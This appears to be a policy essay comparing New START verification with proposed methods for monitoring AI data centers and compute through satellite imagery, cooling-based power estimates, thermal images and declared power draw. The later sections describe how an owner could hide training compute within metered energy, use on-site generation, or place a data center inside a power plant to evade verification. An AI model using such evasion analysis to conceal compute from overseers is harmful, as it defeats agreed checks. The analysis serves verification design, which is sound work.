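Schneider thinks Russia could have built a secret force by leaving five or ten mobile missiles a year out of its reports. The Congressional Research Service considered large-scale hoarding unlikely, because Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year to its force, compared with dozens in the 1980s. If it had hidden another five or ten a year, it would have been concealing a third or more of its output. The United States also had 15 years of START counts as a baseline.

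New START also dropped START's rule for counting warheads, a change that mattered more for satellites. START had attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, usually the largest number its owner had tested it with. If a type counted as six warheads, 100 silos of them counted as 600, even if some of the missiles carried fewer. A satellite could count the silos, and inspectors only had to check that no missile carried more than six.

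New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. If 100 missiles carried four warheads each, they counted as 400. Crews could later load two more on each missile, for a total of 600, and the silos would look the same from above. New START therefore depended more on inspectors for its warhead limit than START did, although they made fewer inspections.

By contrast, each bomber counted as one warhead. Neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count. The rule was easy to check but inaccurate, since a bomber could carry 16 or more warheads.

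Over the whole period, counting rules probably made more inspections unnecessary than displays did. SALT avoided warhead inspections by limiting launchers, and New START avoided arguments about bomber weapons by assigning each bomber an arbitrary number of them. In each case the two governments accepted a less accurate limit because they could check it more easily.

### The end of the New START inspections

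The United States and Russia paused inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. They extended the treaty for five years in 2021, but the inspectors never went back. On 8 August 2022, Russia told the United States that it was temporarily exempting its sites from inspection. It complained that the American terms for restarting would in practice keep Russian inspectors out of the United States.

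Schneider calls this explanation bogus and suspects that Russia had something to hide. The treaty's commission was due to discuss the problem in Cairo that November, but Russia cancelled the meeting. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, and Russia stopped sending the required notices. The United States responded with countermeasures.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for one more year, without mentioning inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Donald Trump called it badly negotiated and said he wanted a new one. *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (Tandon, 2026) reports that his spokeswoman said "Not to my knowledge" when asked whether the two countries had agreed to respect the old limits in the meantime. But the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein,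 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

Six months later the two countries were still not holding talks on a replacement, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Shenzhen that they needed to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026).

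Inspectors counted no warheads for almost the last six years of New START. For the last three of those years, the United States also did not have Russia's declarations to compare with its satellite images.

### What American officials could still judge

The State Department reported to Congress on the treaty each year, and in 2022, after two years without inspections, it still certified that Russia was complying. Russia was sending data and notices at the time, but Schneider argues that the department had taken Russia's word.

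In its next report, the department said it could not certify Russia's compliance. It judged that Russia had not engaged in "significant activity above the Treaty limits" in 2022 and was "likely" under the warhead limit at the end of the year. Morić and Korda report that in January 2025 the department had "high confidence" that there had been no large-scale activity above the limits.

The high confidence applied only to large-scale activity. The department did not claim to know whether Russia had 1,540 warheads or 1,600, which would exceed the treaty limit of 1,550. In its January 2026 report, the department estimated that Russia had not significantly exceeded the limits, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*. Schneider writes that the department also revealed in 2026 that Russia had likely exceeded them more than once. Both statements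 can be true if the excess was small.

Morić and Korda take the 2025 assessment as evidence that remote monitoring could detect significant violations for at least two years after the last inspection. By the time of the assessment, nearly five years had passed since that inspection, which would make the achievement more impressive. American analysts saw no large violation, but this is reassuring only if they would have detected one, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies can check that.

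Some official claims about monitoring from space are about detecting nuclear explosions. In May 2026 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, told senators that American sensors watched the world "24/7," as reported in Sputnik's *US Monitoring Global Nuclear Activities 24/7 After Expiration of New START* (2026). He was talking about explosion sensors, which cannot count missiles or warheads.

### The critics' case and the supporters' reply

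Schneider mainly argues that satellites cannot count warheads on closed missiles, and that New START had given up the fixed warhead numbers that would have made counting unnecessary. He adds that the United States would not have fought so hard for inspections in earlier treaties if it could have verified warheads remotely. Russia could therefore have loaded extra warheads after March 2020 with little risk. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, had said that Russia could rapidly add several hundred warheads, and by some estimates a thousand, without deploying another missile.

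This shows that Russia could have cheated. Schneider's evidence that it did is much weaker. He notes that the commander of Russia's missile forces has repeatedly claimed about 400 ICBMs on combat duty, some 100 more than Russia's treaty data would allow. The commander also said that Russia had cut its strategic warheads by two-thirds since the Cold War. Schneider applies that cut to the Cold War peak of about 10,000 and concludes that Russia has some 3,300. But a rounded fraction in a speech is poor evidence of a secret arsenal, and the 400 ICBMs may include missiles that the treaty counted differently.

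Schneider's paper came out in June 2026 but collects articles going back to 2014, so supporters of the treaty had already answered much of it. In November 2022 Gottemoeller argued that satellites, other remote sensors and Russia's own data had let the United States monitor Russian forces closely. Schneider presents this as a claim that inspections are unnecessary, but Gottemoeller called resuming them "a critical goal" in her article's title, and in 2020 she had described them as the way to confirm declared warheads. She and Schneider therefore agreed that satellites could not confirm declared warheads, but disagreed about how much the United States could still learn without that confirmation.

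Morić and Korda add that inspections rarely uncover direct violations, and they think a party's refusal to cooperate is a better warning sign. This argument is slightly awkward for supporters, because Russia had been refusing to cooperate since 2022. Their stronger point is that a few dozen extra warheads would hardly create a strategic imbalance that endangered American security, and the State Department found in January 2025 that no such imbalance existed.

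A rough calculation shows how much the missing inspections might have found. Suppose Russia had 450 deployed missiles and secretly put three extra warheads on 45 of them, or one in ten. This would add 135 warheads, about 9 percent of the treaty limit. If inspectors picked ten missiles a year at random, their chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in a year would be:

1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65

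Between March 2020 and February 2026, the United States missed up to about 60 of these inspections. With 60 inspections, the chance of finding an overloaded missile rises above 99 percent, though it would be about 45 percent if Russia had overloaded only one missile in a hundred. The inspections would therefore have been good at finding a moderate violation that lasted for years, which satellites might well have missed, but they were not much use for establishing the exact number of warheads. In 2010 Senator Christopher Bond, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the United States could not reliably verify the 1,550-warhead limit even with them.

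When the treaty expired, much of the argument was about China instead. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate," according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Gottemoeller told the Senate that keeping the limits for another year was still viable, but Charles Richard, a former commander of American nuclear forces, and Tim Morrison, a former Trump adviser, disagreed.

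### Proposals for a treaty without inspectors

Since Russia opposes inspections, some analysts have suggested doing without them for now. The most modest idea is a promise not to interfere with satellites. Al Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control* proposes a treaty that would protect government and commercial satellites in peacetime, so that each country could keep a basic awareness of the others' forces. This would revive one of the duties in the 1972 agreements without requiring any country to display its weapons.

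Morić and Korda go much further in a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists in November 2025, which relies on cooperative measures they call "cooperative technical means." The United States and Russia would first return to New START's limits, data exchanges and notices, then add displays that START never had.

The inspecting side would choose a launcher and a time window. The other side would open the silo door, or the hatches of a submarine in port, while a satellite passed over. Crews would follow the same procedure to show a missile's warheads, by removing its nose cover. Each side could make a limited number of requests a year, either on a schedule or by surprise. The argument for displays is that they would disrupt bases less than visits do, so a treaty could allow more of them.

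Satellite viewing would have one advantage over New START's warhead inspections, which is that the host could leave the warheads uncovered, because a satellite a few hundred kilometres up could not make out sensitive details. In the inspections, the host could cover the warheads to protect secrets, and Russian inspectors complained that the hard covers on American Trident missiles might hide more than the eight warheads they expected.

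Commercial satellites could also make complaints easier to settle. A government could publish a commercial image as evidence without revealing how good its own cameras are, and countries without spy satellites could buy the same images. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, has noted that many such countries dislike relying on monitoring by the few that can afford it.

Some of what inspectors did has no remote equivalent. Under New START, if the host said that an object on a missile was not a nuclear warhead, inspectors could check with a radiation detector. Inspectors also kept the front of the missile in sight while a crew moved it, to make sure nobody removed a warhead on the way. Morić and Korda would avoid moving it by exposing the warheads at the silo, but the crew would still be unwatched until the satellite arrived.

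The paper is not entirely consistent about how well this would work. It states that its measures could provide the same degree of transparency as New START, but also that the chance of detecting a violation would be lower at first. The second claim seems safer, since no country has tried these displays.

They also suggest a simpler option, going back to assigning a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so that satellites would only have to count launchers. But the number is hard to choose. If each missile counted as carrying its maximum load, both countries would be far over the old limit of 1,550. The Federation of American Scientists, cited by Schneider, estimates that the United States could load up to 3,570 warheads on its existing forces and Russia up to 2,475. A lower number per missile would preserve the old limit but let both sides load extra warheads without breaking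 it.

Verifying stored warheads would still require some inspectors. Satellites cannot see into a bunker, so Morić and Korda propose that inspectors visit certain storage sites to confirm that they are empty, once relations have improved enough to allow it. After that, satellites would monitor the sites for new construction or large deliveries. The visits might be easier to accept than those under New START, because inspectors would go only to sites the host had declared free of nuclear weapons.

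## What satellites reveal about a declared data center

A data center is easier to monitor than a mobile missile because it stays in one place and takes a long time to build. Most take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026). Once a government has declared a site, even one clear photograph a month would record most of the construction.

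After a data center opens, its exterior hardly changes and its computers are out of sight, so an analyst has to rely mainly on its power and cooling equipment.

### What stands outside the building

The federation's guide covers "hyperscale" sites, those with a capacity of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at 10 metres per pixel, can show land clearing and the construction of large buildings. Identifying the equipment requires commercial images at 50 centimetres per pixel or finer.

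| Feature | Appearance from above | Pixel size needed | What can mislead an analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction site | Cleared land, then foundations and roofs | About 10 m | Any large building project looks similar at first |
| Data hall | The largest building, with a flat and often pale roof | 50 cm | Warehouses have similar roofs |
| Substation | A grey lot with steel frames, transformers and cables | 50 cm | It may be indoors, or serve a neighbour |
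| Gas turbines | Neat rows with round exhaust stacks and square air filters | 50 cm | The power plant may be somewhere else |
| Backup generators | Narrow boxes in rows beside the hall, without fans | 50 cm | They resemble other container-like equipment |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans | 50 cm | Some air-cooled equipment looks similar |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with many small fans | 30 cm or less to count the fans | Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors |

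Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a public database of large AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation distinguishes data centers from warehouses and factories. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

These signs vary by country and company. Substations may be indoors in hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates, and in China they are often inside a rectangular building with cables coming out. The power supply may also be in a different state from the data center. The AI company xAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2, its second data center in Memphis, Tennessee, across the border in Mississippi, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

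Commercial images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so monitoring a declared site would be cheap compared with sending inspectors.

### A building that fell behind its press releases

In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed disturbed soil inside a new perimeter, so this claim was accurate. On 21 April 2025 the company said the site's "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations.

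The federation concludes from this image that the steel could not have been ready. The image was taken 18 days before the press release, which leaves a little doubt, but later images remove most of it. What looks like the steel framework was only nearing completion around 22 August, and part of the foundation at the eastern end was still bare. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

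The company had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025. By April 2025 it expected to finish the first phase in December 2026, which fits the images much better. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes a similar dispute in the United States, where SynMax, which analyses satellite images, expected several large projects to miss their deadlines by more than three months, while the companies involved denied any delay.

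In these cases, the companies seem to have exaggerated how much they had built. A government under a limit on compute would instead be tempted to declare a smaller site than it was building. Satellites could detect an undeclared hall next to a declared one, but not extra chips inside a declared hall.

As with missile silos, the best time to photograph a data hall may be before the roof goes on. Images of the foundations can show how the builder plans to arrange the racks of computers, which gives a rough idea of the hall's capacity.

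### Turbines and substations in Memphis

The federation's other case is Colossus, xAI's first Memphis data center, which it says has 200,000 AI chips. In 2024 officials offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines there. By April 2025, photographs from an airplane showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began dismantling the extra turbines, and in July it obtained approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from 19 October 2025 showed 12.

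The federation notes that a satellite could have revealed the extra turbines too. This matters for a treaty because a foreign airplane would need permission to fly over the site. Turbines suit remote monitoring because anyone can count them in a photograph and compare the total with the number in a permit. The photograph does not show how many are running, so it would be less useful for checking a limit on electricity generation.

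Colossus also has three substations. In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, labelled two of them on a Google Earth image. One could supply 8 megawatts and the other, still to be built, would supply 150. The third looks about the same size as the second, so the federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. The utility said that xAI had requested another 150 megawatts and that a new substation was being built to provide it.

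The inference was right, but it was an easy case. The analyst could compare the substation with a similar one next door whose capacity was already public. The utility had also released its own figure in May 2025, five months before the satellite image, so this was not a blind test. Even the known substation supplied 142 megawatts instead of the planned 150. An analyst looking at an isolated substation in another country would probably do worse.

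### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's method estimates how much power a data center can use from the size of its cooling system, since the cooling has to match the heat the site produces. This can work without a neighbour for comparison.

An analyst first identifies the type of cooling equipment. The next step is to count the units and the fans on each, then measure the fans' diameter and the floor space that each unit takes up. Epoch AI has compared these features with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and uses the results to estimate how much heat one unit can remove. Two formulas then convert this into electrical power:

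IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment can use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for everyone else.

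One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives each tower a capacity of about 30 megawatts, for a total of 210.5. A permit for the building lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every 3 gallons a minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

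The two results differ by less than 1 percent. Cooling capacity is between IT power and total facility power, so if the peak PUE is 1.2, the computers could use between 175 and 211 megawatts and the whole building between 211 and 253. The permit confirms only the conversion from fans to cooling capacity, and estimating electricity use from that capacity still depends on Epoch AI's assumptions.

### How far off the estimate can be

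Manufacturers' data suggest that a unit's real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. Capacity depends heavily on how the owner runs the unit, including the fan speed, which the image does not show. Epoch AI has not found errors that large in practice. Where it had another figure to compare, such as IT power estimated from the number of chips, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure.

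This result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, and the largest error was higher before the adjustment. A further analysis gives a more cautious figure, with estimates of IT power falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For an estimate of 300 megawatts, the true value would be between about 214 and 420 megawatts four times in five.

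The federation reports that Epoch AI's calculations put Colossus at roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300 megawatts. The range is wide partly because Epoch AI doesn't know the fan speeds and has to assume standard values for equipment it cannot test. Colossus also has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, which an analyst has to tell apart and model separately.

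The published figure of 300 megawatts falls within the range, but the range is so wide that a figure would be unlikely to fall outside it. The figure also matches the power xAI requested from the grid, and the gas turbines could supply more. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, updated in June 2026, puts the site's IT power at 340 megawatts. With a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, the whole facility would need about 410 to 480 megawatts, near the top of the earlier range.

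Misidentifying the equipment can produce a much larger error. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts (1,500 megawatts), which was unrealistic for a building of its size. An inspector on the ground could presumably have identified the equipment from its label.

The method is more convincing when a claim far exceeds the estimate. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt, but Epoch AI found only about 350 megawatts of cooling in a satellite image, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The claim was almost three times the estimate, well outside the usual error. By August, Epoch AI expected the finished site to have about 1,390 megawatts of cooling, and suggested that mobile coolers could help it support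 1,500 megawatts of IT power. Mobile coolers would complicate a treaty because an owner could bring them in after analysts had counted the fixed equipment in satellite images.

Other documents can narrow the estimate. Epoch AI compared six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. American air quality permits often list the number and capacity of a site's backup generators. These generators can supply the full peak load at many sites, but increasingly not at the largest AI data centers.

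Much of this precision therefore depends on local governments publishing permits and companies talking about their projects. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45 percent of the world's deployed AI compute on 6 November 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. Most of the sites are in the United States, where documents are relatively easy to find. Analysts would often know less about sites in countries that publish fewer documents, unless a treaty required those countries' governments to provide the missing information.

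### What the roof still hides

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. As the Federation of American Scientists describes their argument, it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a data center has, what type they are or how much power they use.

The federation concedes that satellites cannot see the chips, but replies that images can still verify visible equipment and construction, and support broad estimates of capacity. Someone who had helped compile Epoch AI's database wrote this reply, so its favourable view of the database's method is not independent. But the examples from Ajman and Colossus 2 support the reply, since in both cases an image contradicted a company's public claim.

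Heim and Pilz still seem to be right about the chips. Epoch AI usually infers their type from its records of which company owns which chips, assuming that new chips go into use about three months after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists four types of Google chip at that site, all of them estimates. The number of chips is also an estimate, based on the site's power and the assumed type. An owner could replace old chips with better ones that use the same amount of electricity without having to change anything outside.

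Satellites also cannot show what the chips are doing, or for whom. In May 2026 Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, signed an agreement to use all the compute at Colossus. A site could pass to a different company, or switch from serving customers to training a new AI system, without any visible construction.

Indoor cooling also limits what satellites can reveal. Amazon's standard data center design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. When it launched the database, Epoch AI argued in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that the massive chillers of a large data center are hard to hide, but its cooling model does not cover Amazon's design. The institute expects the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into the same space. That is probably true for companies that want to save money,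 but a government with something to hide might accept a less efficient building.

Heim and Pilz's objection about power is now stronger against measuring use than against estimating capacity. Chillers stay in place whether or not anyone turns them on, so counting them can confirm how much cooling the owner has installed, but finding out whether the site is running requires observing it while it operates.

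Ordinary satellite photographs sometimes show whether a data center is operating. An image of Meta's data center in Eagle Mountain, Utah, showed cars parked at the entrances of two buildings and coloured smears on many of the cooling fans. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats this as strong evidence that both buildings were operating. The fans' movement causes the smears, probably because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. The smears do not show how heavily the computers are being used.

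### Measuring heat from orbit

A thermal camera can detect infrared radiation from warm surfaces, such as a working chiller or transformer, even at night. Older public satellites such as Landsat also detect heat, but in much less detail. Anthony Baker, the chief executive of the British company SatVu, told The National that SatVu can see a vehicle, while the older satellites can see a building (*Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings*, 2026).

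A satellite's thermal camera cannot see through a data center's roof, but it detects heat that reaches the outside, from which an analyst can infer what is happening indoors. SatVu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that its images can show when a data center starts operating and which substations and cooling units are under load. One image covers 16 square kilometres, enough to include a large site and its surroundings.

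SatVu is selling these images, but the public evidence for its claims is thin. Its main example is a thermal picture of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, which shows heat from the cooling systems and substations. SatVu released the picture in December 2025 and described it as showing "near-real-time activity" (SatVu 2025). But it was most likely about two years old by then, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, because HotSat-1, the satellite that took it, had failed in December 2023. Bitcoin mining also uses different chips from AI. The picture shows that a satellite can detect a large computing site at work, but not how accurately anyone can measure the site's power draw.

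HotSat-1's replacement, HotSat-2, went into orbit on 30 March 2026. It can make out details as small as 3.5 metres, enough to distinguish many of the larger pieces of equipment at a data center but not the small fans on a chiller. The first pictures, published in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), show energy sites in Cuba, India and Australia. The Cuban site is a refinery, photographed two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. Commercial service began by the end of June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). There appears to be no published HotSat-2 image of a data center so far, or any test comparing such images with metered electricity use.

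Such a test would be useful because analysts cannot read megawatts directly from a thermal image of a warm chiller. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that HotSat-2 records mid-wave infrared, at about 3.7 to 5 micrometres. Measuring the absolute temperature of the sea requires two longer wavelengths, near 11 and 12 micrometres, so that analysts can correct for water vapour in the air. The satellites that record both of these wavelengths produce much less detailed images. Moisture would presumably complicate measurements on land too. Even with an accurate temperature, an analyst would still need to know how much air or water was carrying the heat away.

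Comparing images of the same site over time should be easier. If half the chillers are warm one month and all of them are warm the next, the site is probably using more power, although hotter weather could have a similar effect. The owner would struggle to evade this check by shutting down whenever a satellite passed, because large training runs can last for weeks. SatVu eventually wants enough satellites to photograph a site 20 times a day, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. Thick cloud would block some of the pictures.

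Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to work out whether a data center is operating and what equipment it has. A drone can get much closer than a satellite, but under a treaty it would need the host's permission to fly there.

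## What declared power draw would add

A thermal image can show that a data center's chillers are warm, but the owner can read the site's power draw off a meter. If owners had to declare that figure, analysts would not have to infer it from fans and heat, and could use it to estimate how much computing the site was doing.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) made an early case for energy monitoring, listing it among ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centers. They classed it as a national technical means because a government could obtain grid data by espionage or measure the grid with its own devices. Economists had already used energy data to argue that China was overstating its growth.

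Wasil and colleagues thought that anyone who knew how much energy reached a data center could reasonably estimate the calculations done there, but that such a coarse method might detect only large violations. In 2026 other researchers began to test how well power readings work against an owner who is trying to cheat.

### From megawatts to calculations

To convert power into compute, an analyst first subtracts the power used for cooling and other overhead. Dividing the rest by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server, gives the number of chips. The analyst then multiplies by each chip's top speed and by its utilization, the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice:

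calculations per second = (facility power − overhead) ÷ power per chip × top speed × utilization

Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts and 80 of them reach the computers. Each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server, can do 10^15 calculations a second, and achieves 40 percent of that:

80,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW = 57,143 chips

57,143 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2.3 × 10^19 calculations per second

At this rate the site would take about 51 days to do 10^26 calculations. An American executive order used that number as a reporting threshold for training runs from October 2023 until January 2025, according to Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026).

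The inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration, and some affect the result more than others. Under Epoch AI's usual assumptions about overhead, 71 to 83 megawatts would reach the computers, and the run would take 49 to 57 days. Varying utilization from 30 to 50 percent gives a range of 41 to 68 days.

The format of the numbers can matter much more. Chips can use 8-, 16- or 32-bit numbers, and shorter numbers take less energy but are less precise. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy per calculation on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. The table applies their results to the 80 megawatts in the example. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.

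| Calculation on an A100 | Energy per calculation | Time for 10^26 calculations at 80 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, all zeros (the cheapest case) | 0.79 picojoules | 11 days |
| 16-bit, cheapest data | 1.10 picojoules | 16 days |
| 16-bit, most expensive data | 2.19 picojoules | 32 days |
| 32-bit, most expensive data | 19.5 picojoules | 282 days |

A real site would take longer, because these figures leave out the energy used by the rest of the server and come from chips that were multiplying almost constantly. The example's chip uses 3.5 picojoules per calculation, including the rest of the server and idle time.

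The answer also changes with each generation of chips. The A100's top speed for 16-bit calculations is 312 trillion a second, less than a third of the speed in the example. If an A100 and its share of the server used 0.7 kilowatts, the same site could run 114,000 of them and would need about 81 days. With a future chip that did twice as many calculations per joule as the one in the example, the site would need 25 days. A declaration of megawatts is therefore hard to interpret unless the owner also declares which chips it has.

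### Capacity, draw and energy

Permitted capacity, the most power a site may take from the grid or generate for itself, does not prove that the chips are there. Metered draw is often well below permitted capacity. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes earlier measurements in which chips used less than their rated maximum, and operators could reduce the chips' draw further by capping their power or fixing their clock speed. If a 100-megawatt site draws 60 megawatts, its computing can be using no more than 60 megawatts at that moment, but the reading does not show what the site was doing an hour earlier.

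To put an upper limit on the total size of a training run, an analyst needs to know its energy use, which is power draw added up over time. In the example, drawing 100 megawatts for 51 days uses about 122,000 megawatt-hours. A site drawing a steady 14 megawatts would use about the same amount in a year, so an hourly record could distinguish a short, intense training run from a small data center that runs constantly, but an annual total could not.

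An hourly record might also hint at the type of work. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that a training run typically keeps thousands of chips at or near their rated power for several days to several months. The power drawn by inference, which means running a finished AI system for its users, varies with the number of requests. Seven weeks of nearly constant draw would look more like training.

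This is weak evidence, however, because a site can run both training and inference. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a data center that serves users first and gives the remaining chips to training and other batch jobs, which smooths the site's total draw. An owner could therefore do a training run during an inference service's quiet hours, and the hourly record would look like that of any busy site.

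### Checking the declared figure

An electricity utility keeps its own records of how much power each customer uses, for billing. A company that declared too little power draw would have to explain why its bills showed more. This check is weaker against a government, which may own the utility or be able to order it to change its records.

Satellite images can be used to check declared power draw against evidence the owner cannot alter. The size of a site's substation puts a rough ceiling on how much power the site can take from the grid. Epoch AI's cooling estimates could expose an owner who declared 100 megawatts and had cooling for 300, but probably not one whose true capacity was 120.

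A false figure for power draw is harder to check. If the owner of a 100-megawatt site declared that it was using only 50 megawatts, thermal images might reveal that a building supposedly shut down was still running. They would be unlikely to show that the whole site was running at 80 percent of capacity instead of 50.

Electricity generated on site is a further problem because it never passes through the utility's meter. Suppose the site in the example takes 100 megawatts from the grid and generates another 60 with its own gas turbines. An analyst with only the utility's records would expect 10^26 calculations to take 51 days, but the site could finish in 32. Analysts could count the turbines in satellite images, as at Colossus, and gas delivery records could help show how long the turbines ran, if the owner or the gas supplier provided them.

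This problem is likely to grow. The Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group, reports that the Trump administration is encouraging companies to build their own power generation and that many are choosing natural gas. Wasil and colleagues also mention a more deliberate way to evade detection, putting the data center inside a power plant. It could then take electricity before any reached the grid, and its heavy electrical equipment and waste heat would attract little attention there.

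A meter on the cables that feed the computers would avoid most of these difficulties, since it would measure the power whatever its source. The inspecting side would have to own the meter and protect it against tampering. Somebody would also have to visit the site to install it and check that no other cables feed the computers.

### How much work an accurate reading can miss

Even a perfect meter leaves a lot of room for cheating, because the energy needed for a calculation depends on choices that the owner controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated how much extra work an owner could do without the total energy looking too high for an honest run. They assumed that the owner did the work it declared and that inspectors could confirm its number format.

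An honest owner might be working with data that takes 2.19 picojoules per 16-bit calculation, so inspectors have to accept a power draw that high. A cheat can do the declared work on data that takes only 1.10 picojoules per calculation and use the remaining energy for hidden work. The hidden calculations that need the least energy, in 8-bit format, take about 0.51 picojoules each. The cheat can free up a little more energy by keeping the chip's idle power low, since inspectors don't know exactly what it should be.

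The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If *h* is the share of the chip's full 16-bit capacity that the declared work takes up, the two limits are:

energy limit = *h* × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26

time limit = (1 − *h*) × 2

The 0.26 allows for the uncertainty in idle power, and the 2 accounts for the chip doing 8-bit calculations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The lower of the two limits applies, so a cheating owner can hide the most when they are equal, which happens when the declared work takes up 42 percent of capacity. Both limits are then 1.16, so the owner could hide more calculations than the chip could do in 16-bit format running at full speed the whole time.

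This is a worst case that perhaps no real program could reach. The figure falls to 0.91 if we use the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues measured rather than the ones Nvidia published. They also tried the trick on a real chip by matching an honest run with a cheating run that used the same energy. The cheating run hid work equal to as much as 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

The hidden calculations that use the least energy are useless, because they only multiply zeros. When the researchers ran part of a real language model in 8-bit format, each calculation took at least 2.53 picojoules. With that figure, the formula still gives a limit of about 0.4 for a chip working at about 80 percent of capacity on declared tasks. The researchers reduced the limit to 0.059, but only by assuming that inspectors could also repeat the declared work on their own chips and observe the clock speed of the owner's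 chips. No method for observing the clock speed is ready for use.

The researchers concluded that power readings alone constrain compute only "weakly", which supports Wasil and colleagues' caveat more than the hope Wasil's group had of a reasonable estimate. All the measurements come from A100 chips, and the researchers have no version of the formula for a whole data center, where an owner could also choose how to spread the work among thousands of chips.

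The formula gives a better result for a site that is supposed to be idle. If the declared work is zero, only the 0.26 term remains, and it falls to about 0.05 with a realistic power draw for hidden work. Power readings should therefore be much better at confirming a shutdown than at enforcing a limit on a busy site.

### Telling training from other work

If an agreement restricted training but not inference, inspectors would have to find training among a great deal of permitted work. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) cites a projection by Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, that inference will account for 85 percent of AI's computing load by 2028.

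In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought it would probably be difficult to classify a chip's work from its power use if a government was trying to hide that work. They expected better results if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could record the power use of known tasks. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), repeated the idea in its 2026 *Summary* of their report.

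Power draw might help distinguish training from inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, and the site's power draw rises and falls with this cycle. Ko and Zhu (2025) modelled these swings in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* because the swings could disturb the electricity grid. Inference usually has no regular rhythm, since requests arrive at random.

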